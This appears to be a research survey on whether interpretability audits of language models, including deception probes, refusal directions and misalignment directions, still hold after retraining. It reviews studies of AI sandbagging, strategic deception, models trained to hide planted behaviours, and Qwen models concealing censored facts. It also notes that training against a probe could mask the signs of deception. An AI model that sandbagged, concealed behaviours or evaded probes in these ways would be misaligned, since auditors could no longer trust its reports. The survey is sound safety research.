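A deception probe can fail on a new model because training changed the model's internals, or because the probe never learned to recognise deception in general. Researchers often change the model and the test situations together, which makes these causes hard to tell apart. Testing the probe in new situations on a single model shows how much of the failure comes from the probe's training data.

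### Probes for the intention to deceive

Several later studies build on deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. Researchers give a model a simple statement of fact as its own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the training data might include "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. The probe therefore has to detect the effect of the instruction and can't rely on whether the statement is true.

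Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more elaborate situations. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an insider tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets like these.

An AUROC of 0.96 means that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe flags nine of them along with 5% of the honest ones, it raises about 50 false alarms for nine correct ones. In practice, these probes often flag fiction and role-play.

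The same method did much worse on Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. AUROC was 0.984 for a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 for sandbagging and 0.374 for one set of questions that pressured the model to lie. Besides the model, the lies may also have differed from those in the original study, because Gemma generated the test answers.

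They also trained 2,000 probes to see which choices mattered. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. For the pressure questions, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. That gain is an upper bound, because they picked the best of 23 pairs of instructions after seeing the results. But probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained something that separated honest answers from deceptive ones.

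### New kinds of deception in the same model

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the kind of deception. They trained a probe in Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging and on the trading bot's reports.

They suspected that the probe was relying on superficial features of the role-play data. To find better features, they split the training activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each of the first 100 components, a language model read the training examples at both extremes and rated whether the difference between them would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating and trained a new probe on those alone.

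| Components used by the role-play probe | Sandbagging | Insider-trading report |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, no selection | 0.606 | 0.706 |
| The 19 that the language model rated highest | 0.662 | 0.881 |
| The best set, chosen with labelled target data | 0.832 | 0.929 |

The last row shows that role-play data was enough to train a fairly good sandbagging detector, provided that the probe used the right components. Finding those components without sandbagging examples is much harder, and using the language model's ratings to choose them achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. The components that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred. These results come from one layer of one model, with one source of training data.

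Changing the language of the test data seems to affect lie detection less than changing the kind of lie. Nyoma found that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

Training can also affect how similarly a model represents different kinds of lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general truth directions and domain-specific ones, and that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds. A probe trained on ordinary lies might therefore catch sycophantic ones in a base model but miss them in its chat version. The general direction also did little to control the model. Steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the domain-specific directions increased it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed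 Deception* (2026) likewise finds that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it.

If a probe scores 0.95 on an old model's role-play and 0.6 on a new model's sandbagging, an auditor can't conclude that the new model's training caused the drop, because the probe might have scored just as low on the old model's sandbagging. To isolate the effect of training, the auditor needs to run the same kinds of test on both models.

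### Which answers count as deceptive?

Even a matched test needs correct labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe three sources of doubt about labels and argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome.

A model may give a misleading answer out of habit, without planning to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have just picked up a habit of writing that way.

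A model that lies in a test may also be playing a role. In one common test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in this test, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The insider-trading test has the same problem, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot.

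Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen."

These doubts make it hard to interpret even a high AUROC and to compare scores between models. A probe could score 0.96 by detecting that the model is acting, and then miss real attempts to mislead developers. Newer and larger models generally judged the scenarios in the secret-agent dataset less plausible, so the same prompt might produce a real attempt to deceive in one model and only acting in its successor. The probe's score could then fall because the labels are no longer accurate, even if both models represent deception the same way.

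Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently test whether the probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes fail on it. They recommend varying a scenario to see whether the model's behaviour changes with what its listener believes, which takes more work than labelling single answers.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control because they can compare a model before and after it acquires a flaw. A much-studied case is emergent misalignment, the effect behind Syed's experiments. After training on insecure code, a model may praise dictators or recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. The effect largely disappears when the same code is presented as teaching material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter.

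Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that become misaligned through different data share an internal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their results. Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction in each fine-tuned model as a difference between average activations. The directions from different training sets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's own direction throughout the model reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing that same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

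This is strong causal evidence that one direction can work across different fine-tuning data. But every model in the study started from the same released checkpoint, so the result doesn't show that the direction would work in a separately pretrained model. When Syed tried to map such directions between model families, they had little more effect than random ones, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

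The data may also have been more alike than it seems. Li, Dai and colleagues point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the usual datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice all involve people asking for advice. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on a wider range of data and compared the resulting directions.

| Training data of the two fine-tuned models | Starting model | Average cosine similarity |
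|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice; insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice; unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice; the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |

The direction produced by training on harmful medical advice was closer to the one produced by training on odd tastes in music than to the one produced by training on the same medical advice written as code. The shared direction may therefore reflect the conversational format of the data as well as misalignment.

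Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, so an auditor who reused this direction as a safety measure would have made the model worse. Removing the model's own direction lowered misaligned answers to 1.30%. The comparison covers one pair of models and has no random direction as a control, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the increase because the count includes only coherent answers.

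There is some evidence that the agreement among models trained on advice data extends to their components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on the medical, financial and sports data. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five every time, which would almost never happen by chance. Restoring the original behaviour of each model's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the financial version, 42% to 11% in the sports version and 39% to 23% in the medical version. Restoring random heads changed these rates by less than six percentage points. However, they estimated all three misalignment directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written, so the method may have favoured agreement.

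Nadaf suggests that such models agree because the structure may exist before fine-tuning starts. Nadaf compared an ordinary Qwen chat model's activations on identical answers when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as careful. This produced a small set of directions, mostly shared across four subjects. Removing them throughout fine-tuning kept misaligned answers at 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% with random directions removed. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have removed its ability to portray any bad character.

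If Nadaf is right, results agree across models fine-tuned from one checkpoint because the models inherit the same directions. An auditor would then have a reason to reuse a misalignment direction among them. That reason is weaker when the training format changes, and it doesn't apply to a model with different pretraining. Emergent misalignment itself also depends on small details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently rapid cure for it was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

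### Traces of narrow training

To test detectors, researchers train models to have a known flaw, so they know what the detector should find. These models are called model organisms. The tests are reliable only if training a flaw in on purpose doesn't make it unusually easy to detect.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the difference in activations between a finetuned model and its original often reveals the planted behaviour, even on unrelated text. They ran 33 model organisms and the models they came from on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference over the first few tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial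 advice, the model answered a request for a joke with stock tips.

An AI agent used this information to try to work out what each model had learned, and it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, despite having ten times as many interactions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every training example concerned the same subject and a model could predict the examples better by always favoring it. When they removed the difference from the activations, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text.

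Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. In some cases the model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the change. Broad chat training left few traces or none. A detector's success on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence that it would find flaws a model acquires during ordinary post-training, which uses far more varied data.

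### The same hidden behaviour, trained in different ways

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the training in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. Each was also trained in one of two ways not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

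Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with models trained on documents, the easiest type, and 22.2% with models trained on conversations, the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same.

How much the internal tools helped also depended on the training. With the easiest type of training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from one in 16 to eight. On models with the more effective training against confession, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. This was partly because of how the agent used them. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The result therefore applies only to one agent's use of the tools,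 and a more capable agent might do better.

AuditBench doesn't ensure that each type of training produces an equally strong behaviour, and a stronger behaviour should be easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed each quirk about equally often. The success of four internal tools still varied widely. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to find, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model.

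Szablewski and colleagues designed one of the seven methods to be realistic. They repeated a stage of the developer's own post-training with some of the data changed to favour the quirk, which is closer to how a model might pick up a bias by accident. The quirk was often among the hardest to detect in these models. A detector's score can therefore depend on how a model learned a behaviour, even when the behaviour and its strength are the same.

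### Do planted flaws predict natural ones?

Realism has several aspects, so it is too simple to conclude that realistic flaws are harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) note in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. Some models they examined had learned to answer only yes or no, and gave no reason when asked for one.

The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off the tokens they would predict. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The sample is small and covers only three quirks, so differences between the quirks could explain some of the correlation. Still, narrow training can make a model organism unrealistically easy to read, and training that damages the model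 can make it unrealistically hard to read.

Smith and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that training a model to deceive may produce only a reflex. They accept that researchers can plant a false belief in a model and train it to hide that belief, but argue that checking whether the model really holds the belief is as hard as in any other model. A probe that detects such a reflex may miss deception that a model plans.

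The main argument for using model organisms is that they are the only cases with known answers. To calculate how often a detector misses a flaw, researchers need models known to have it. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may not have a flaw. Model organisms also let researchers change the training while keeping the behaviour the same, which is how they discovered that detection depends on training.

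This defence justifies testing tools on models with planted flaws, but it doesn't show that success rates on those models predict success on others. If a tool finds a planted flaw after only one type of training, that is weak evidence that it works. Success across many types is more convincing, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on varied models. Failure is often more informative than success, at least if the planted flaw should have been easy to find and the model is otherwise intact.

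Detectors can also be tested on flaws that released models already have. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models, which know the facts about certain politically sensitive topics but learned to conceal them during their developer's training. A language model that read the answers came close to the best possible score at detecting these lies, and activation probes did about as well. This is encouraging because the researchers didn't train the behaviour in themselves. But they knew in advance which topics the models lie about and what the true answers are. Auditors may not have this information when they look for a disposition that nobody intended, such as the reward-seeking that grew during o3's reinforcement learning.

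## When is it justified to reuse an interpretability audit on a new model?

Model organisms can show that a detector works on some models, but an auditor has to decide whether to trust it on a new one. Repeating every analysis for every release would be slow, and may be impossible for deception, because researchers lack confirmed examples of it. Reusing an old audit is justified only if the two models are alike in the respects that the audit depends on, and checking this can take as much work as a new audit.

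Biologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn about people, as do economists when they expect a policy that worked in one city to work in another. Their methods apply fairly well to language models, with some changes.

### The extrapolator's circle

The easiest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that, under this policy, an extrapolation looks better justified the less researchers know about the two systems, because they know of fewer differences between them.

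A stricter policy is to extrapolate only when both systems use the same mechanism. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) illustrates a problem with this policy. Suppose X causes Y through Z in the system researchers studied. To confirm that the target has the same mechanism, they would have to learn that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But then they would already know that X causes Y in the target, without needing the original study. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Similarly, an auditor who traces the whole refusal circuit in version 2 of a model before trusting the audit of version 1 has audited version 2 directly instead of reusing the first audit.

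Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the two systems are likely to differ in ways that matter. *Models and mechanisms* proposes this method, called comparative process tracing, for animal experiments. It also requires any account of extrapolation to work even if the systems differ in causally relevant ways and information about the target is limited.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People with more exposure to them had more liver cancer, but many of these people also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers couldn't ethically give people the poison, so they compared how the three species break it down. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. Rats were therefore the better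 guide to humans, and the researchers could conclude this without tracing every step in humans. (Khosrowi notes that not everyone agrees that this case escapes the circle.)

If every effect has to pass through one late stage, comparing only that stage between the audited model and the new one can be enough. If a change at the start of the chain still reaches that stage in the new model, any differences in earlier stages evidently don't block it.

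The refusal direction could serve as such a bottleneck. Suppose harmful requests still move version 2's activations along the direction, and removing the direction still makes the model comply. The auditor can then conclude that harmful requests lead to refusal through this direction, without working out how earlier layers detect the harm. This conclusion holds only if refusal has no other route. Some refusals survive the removal of the safety direction, so an auditor has to test for a bottleneck before relying on it. Steel's argument also covers only whether one stage affects another, not how strongly, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how many harmful requests a probe will miss.

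The stages that most need comparing between models are probably those that connect a representation of harm or falsehood to what the model does. Trott expects mechanisms to recur across models most reliably when their function concerns the tokens themselves and clearly helps predict the next one, as with induction heads. Refusal and deception, by contrast, are human concepts, and post-training largely determines how a model acts on them.

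### Cases that the auditor can't observe

Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing works best for explaining effects already observed, such as the liver cancers. It is much less useful for predicting the effect of something nobody has tried in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds. If nobody in a second region has ever had a net, statistics from that region can't show whether people there would sleep under the nets or fish with them.

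Refusal is an easier case than either of these because auditors can experiment on a model in ways that toxicologists can't experiment on people. They can send it thousands of harmful requests and change its activations at will. The circle is then mostly a question of effort, which can be small because a few dozen labelled prompts can be enough to build a new refusal direction.

Strategic deception is closer to the bed nets. If version 2 has never had a reason to mislead its developers, its past activations contain no example of it doing so. If it has misled them, the auditor may not know which answers were lies. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes from the second region. An auditor could likewise test a probe on lies that version 2 is prompted to tell, or on a copy of version 2 trained to deceive. These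 tests are worth doing, but they don't show whether the probe would detect a lie that the model planned for its own reasons.

Khosrowi also suggests asking local people what they would do with a net. Auditors can hardly rely on asking the model what it would do, since they are trying to establish whether its answers are honest.

### Which differences can an auditor correct for?

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a mathematical account of when an experimental result is transportable, meaning that researchers can apply it to a population in which they can only observe and not experiment. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment $x$ on an outcome $y$ in each age group $z$. The population of New York is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is

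$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(x)$ means that the experimenters set the treatment themselves, and the asterisk marks quantities for New York. The formula weights the trial's effect for each age group by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

An auditor can use the same formula when the mix of requests changes. To take invented figures, suppose that removing the refusal direction makes version 1 comply with 90% of direct harmful requests and 40% of those disguised as fiction. If 80% of the requests in the audit were direct, the overall rate was

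$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80.$$

If only half the harmful requests from real users are direct, the expected rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65.$$

The auditor can work this out by counting the requests of each kind, without running another experiment. But the calculation only corrects for a change in the prompts. It doesn't correct for new post-training, which may change how the model responds to each kind of request, just as a treatment might affect New Yorkers differently from people of the same age in Los Angeles.

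Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. Applied to models, they call for different amounts of new work.

| What differs | Example | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How common each case is | More requests disguised as fiction | Reweight the old results |
| The strength of an effect | The refusal direction has less influence on the reply | Measure the effect again |
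| The structure of the mechanism | The model has a second route to refusal | Study the mechanism again |

Pearl and Bareinboim record possible differences between populations in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra arrow pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ. Where there is no extra arrow, the mechanism is assumed to be the same. If every variable has an extra arrow, the populations may share no mechanisms, and the old experiment can't be used to draw conclusions about the new population.

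Further training can change every weight in a model, so a cautious auditor might start with an arrow at every mechanism, marking it as possibly changed. Removing an arrow takes evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, such as the finding that a circuit of 72 heads in LLaMA-7B largely survived fine-tuning. Pearl and Bareinboim take such knowledge as given, so their method doesn't break the extrapolator's circle, but it does show which assumption each reused result depends on. They complain that researchers tend to publish the threats to their conclusions without the assumptions behind them. Many warnings that a finding "may not generalise" have this fault. A list of what has to stay the same for the finding to hold would be more useful to the next auditor.

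### When the measurement itself changes

A probe's score is only a proxy for the property that matters, so a difference in scores between two models may not show whether the old audit's results need correcting. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying a study from one city to another when the study recorded people's language skills but not their age, even though it is age that affects their response to treatment. If average language skills differ between the cities because the residents differ in age, the results need correcting, but if people of the same age learned the language earlier in one city, the results apply unchanged. The recorded data can be identical in both cases.

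If deception scores rise between two versions of a model, the newer version may deceive more often, or the probe may be responding to a change in how the model represents something else. As with a probe carried over from another model, an auditor can tell which only by checking the probe against answers known to be honest or deceptive.

Developers can also make the measurement fail by acting on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, and drug companies then look for ways to lower cholesterol directly. As a result, the old relationship between treatment, cholesterol and disease may no longer apply. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a correction for the case where only the treatment's effect on cholesterol has changed.

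That correction wouldn't help if the link between the marker and the disease had also changed. A developer could cause this kind of change by training version 2 to get a low score on version 1's deception probe. The training might make the model more honest, or it might just change the signs of deception so that the probe misses them. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer used the old probe in training, even if only to select data. If so, a low score from that probe is weak evidence of honesty.

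### What the rules require

Rules about reassessing models mostly concern evaluations in general and contain little about evidence from a model's internals. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the most detailed rules. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The chapter requires a full assessment of severe risks before a developer puts a model on the market. The developer has to update its report on the model if it has good grounds to think the justification for accepting those risks no longer holds. Such grounds include further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. The developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model, but it does not have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

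A developer can also argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full process. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
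- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. Developers may also adopt the idea in their own policies, since METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, includes a section on it in a template for safety frameworks.

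None of the three conditions concerns the model's internals, so a version 2 with the same benchmark scores but a different refusal mechanism could qualify. The condition about known differences also resembles simple induction, because a developer that hasn't looked for a change of mechanism won't know of one. The chapter partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin for missing information and "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. But it assumes developers have this visibility into any model they built, which is generous given how little anyone knows about the mechanisms inside large models.

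Elsewhere, the chapter gives evaluators access to activations "as appropriate", but it doesn't include interpretability in its examples of evaluation methods. It requires developers to test whether their safeguards work and to consider whether they will keep working. A probe that blocks harmful requests would presumably count as a safeguard, so the developer would have to test it. If an auditor used the same probe only as evidence that the model is safe, the chapter's general standards for rigorous evaluations would apply. Those standards include external validity, which in the chapter means whether test results predict behaviour outside the test, not whether they hold for another model.

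### Evaluators inside the developer

Outside evaluators may find such changes easier to track if they work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether evaluators could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations after post-training.

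Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses risks that arise earlier, for example when the company uses a model internally. Access during training would also help auditors judge whether an audit can be reused, because an auditor with several checkpoints can see when a probe stops working and which stage of training caused it. This is much harder to work out from two finished models.

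How much the pilot will help depends on the access OpenAI grants. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise. An evaluator can test a model's behaviour through an ordinary interface, but needs the model's activations to check an old probe and some knowledge of what changed in training to interpret a failure.

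These assessments last weeks or months, and developers keep training new models in the meantime. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. That would also make the results easier to reuse, if each claim included the model version and the conditions under which it would stop being true. The EU chapter already requires developers to list such conditions for their overall judgement that a model's risks are acceptable, and auditors could do the same for each internal finding.

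### A worked example: from version 1 to version 2

Suppose an auditor has validated a refusal probe on version 1 of a chat model by showing that the probe detects harmful requests and that removing the matching direction makes the model comply with them. The developer then trains the model on new data, including refusals that include reasons, to produce version 2.

The procedure below is based on the combined evidence about circuits, directions and probes. It isn't an established standard, and the numbers are only examples.

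An auditor can keep the parts of the old audit that don't depend on the model. The harmful prompts are still harmful, and the code and the design of the controls should still work. The layer used in the old audit is a sensible place to start looking. Less would carry over for a deception probe, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, so the auditor would have to redo the labeling on the new model's answers.

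Before testing version 2, the auditor should repeat the analysis of version 1 with different prompts and seeds. If the probe's AUROC varies between 0.98 and 0.995 across these repeats, a score of 0.985 on version 2 is no sign of a change. Four things then need measuring on version 2:

1. **Whether the behaviour exists.** The auditor sends version 2 the old harmful requests, plus new ones of the kinds that the latest training data covers. If it refuses all of 300 randomly chosen requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it refuses at least 99% of requests of that kind, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.
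2. **Whether the tool still reads it.** The auditor runs the old probe unchanged, then trains a fresh one on version 2 and tests both on prompts that neither has seen.
3. **Whether the direction still has its effect.** The auditor removes the old direction, then a freshly estimated one, and compares the results with those of removing control directions, both random and meaningful.
4. **Whether the threshold is still right.** The auditor counts how many harmful requests the probe misses and how many harmless ones it flags at the old setting.

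A good AUROC on the new model is not a reason to skip checking the threshold, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Suppose that in version 1, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 3.6 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the new training lowers every score by 0.7, the AUROC stays at about 0.995, but the old threshold catches only 72% of harmful requests. If every score rises by 0.7 instead, the threshold catches 98% of harmful requests but flags five times as many harmless ones.

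The results determine how much of the old audit survives.

| Result on version 2 | Consequence for the old audit |
|---|---|
| All four measurements fall within the range of the repeats on version 1 | Its conclusions hold for the kinds of request tested |
| The old probe ranks requests well but makes more errors at the old threshold | Reset the threshold and keep the rest |
| The old probe and direction fail, but fresh ones work | Replace the tools; the old account of the mechanism may still be right |
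| The probe works, but removing either direction no longer makes the model comply | The probe is still usable as a detector, but the claim about how the model refuses is void |
| The model refuses, but no fresh probe or direction works | The internal findings are void |
| The model no longer refuses | The audit's assurance about refusal is void, whatever the probe reads |

The exercise is worthwhile because of the fourth result, which neither a behavioural test nor a check of the probe alone would reveal. Anyone who used the old account, for example to predict which attacks could disable refusal, would be relying on a description of a different model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and an out-of-date audit can easily create it.

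Even the best result can't rule out a new mechanism that writes to the old direction. Checking for one requires tracing the components that feed the direction, which is the laborious work the auditor hoped to avoid. This is probably worth doing when the audit is a main argument for releasing the model, but not when the probe is only used to choose which conversations people review.

With a deception probe, the auditor can complete the procedure for lies the model is instructed to tell. For strategic deception, the auditor can't make even the first measurement, because confirmed cases are lacking. The auditor could therefore conclude that the probe still detects instructed lies in version 2, but its performance on strategic deception would remain as unknown as it was in version 1.

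### Many small updates, or one large one

The effects of small updates can add up. Suppose the probe's detection rate for harmful requests falls by 2 percentage points with each update, while repeated measurements on a single version vary by 3 points. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one will never see a significant change, even though the rate falls by 20 points over ten updates. Auditors should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full audit. Similarly, the EU chapter normally requires a reference model to have gone through the full assessment itself.

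If the new model comes from a separate pretraining run, the old tools will usually need at least a learned conversion. A good coverage score for that conversion is not evidence that the new model has the mechanism, so the auditor still has to make all four measurements with newly built tools. The old audit then mainly provides hypotheses and test materials, which can still save a good deal of time.
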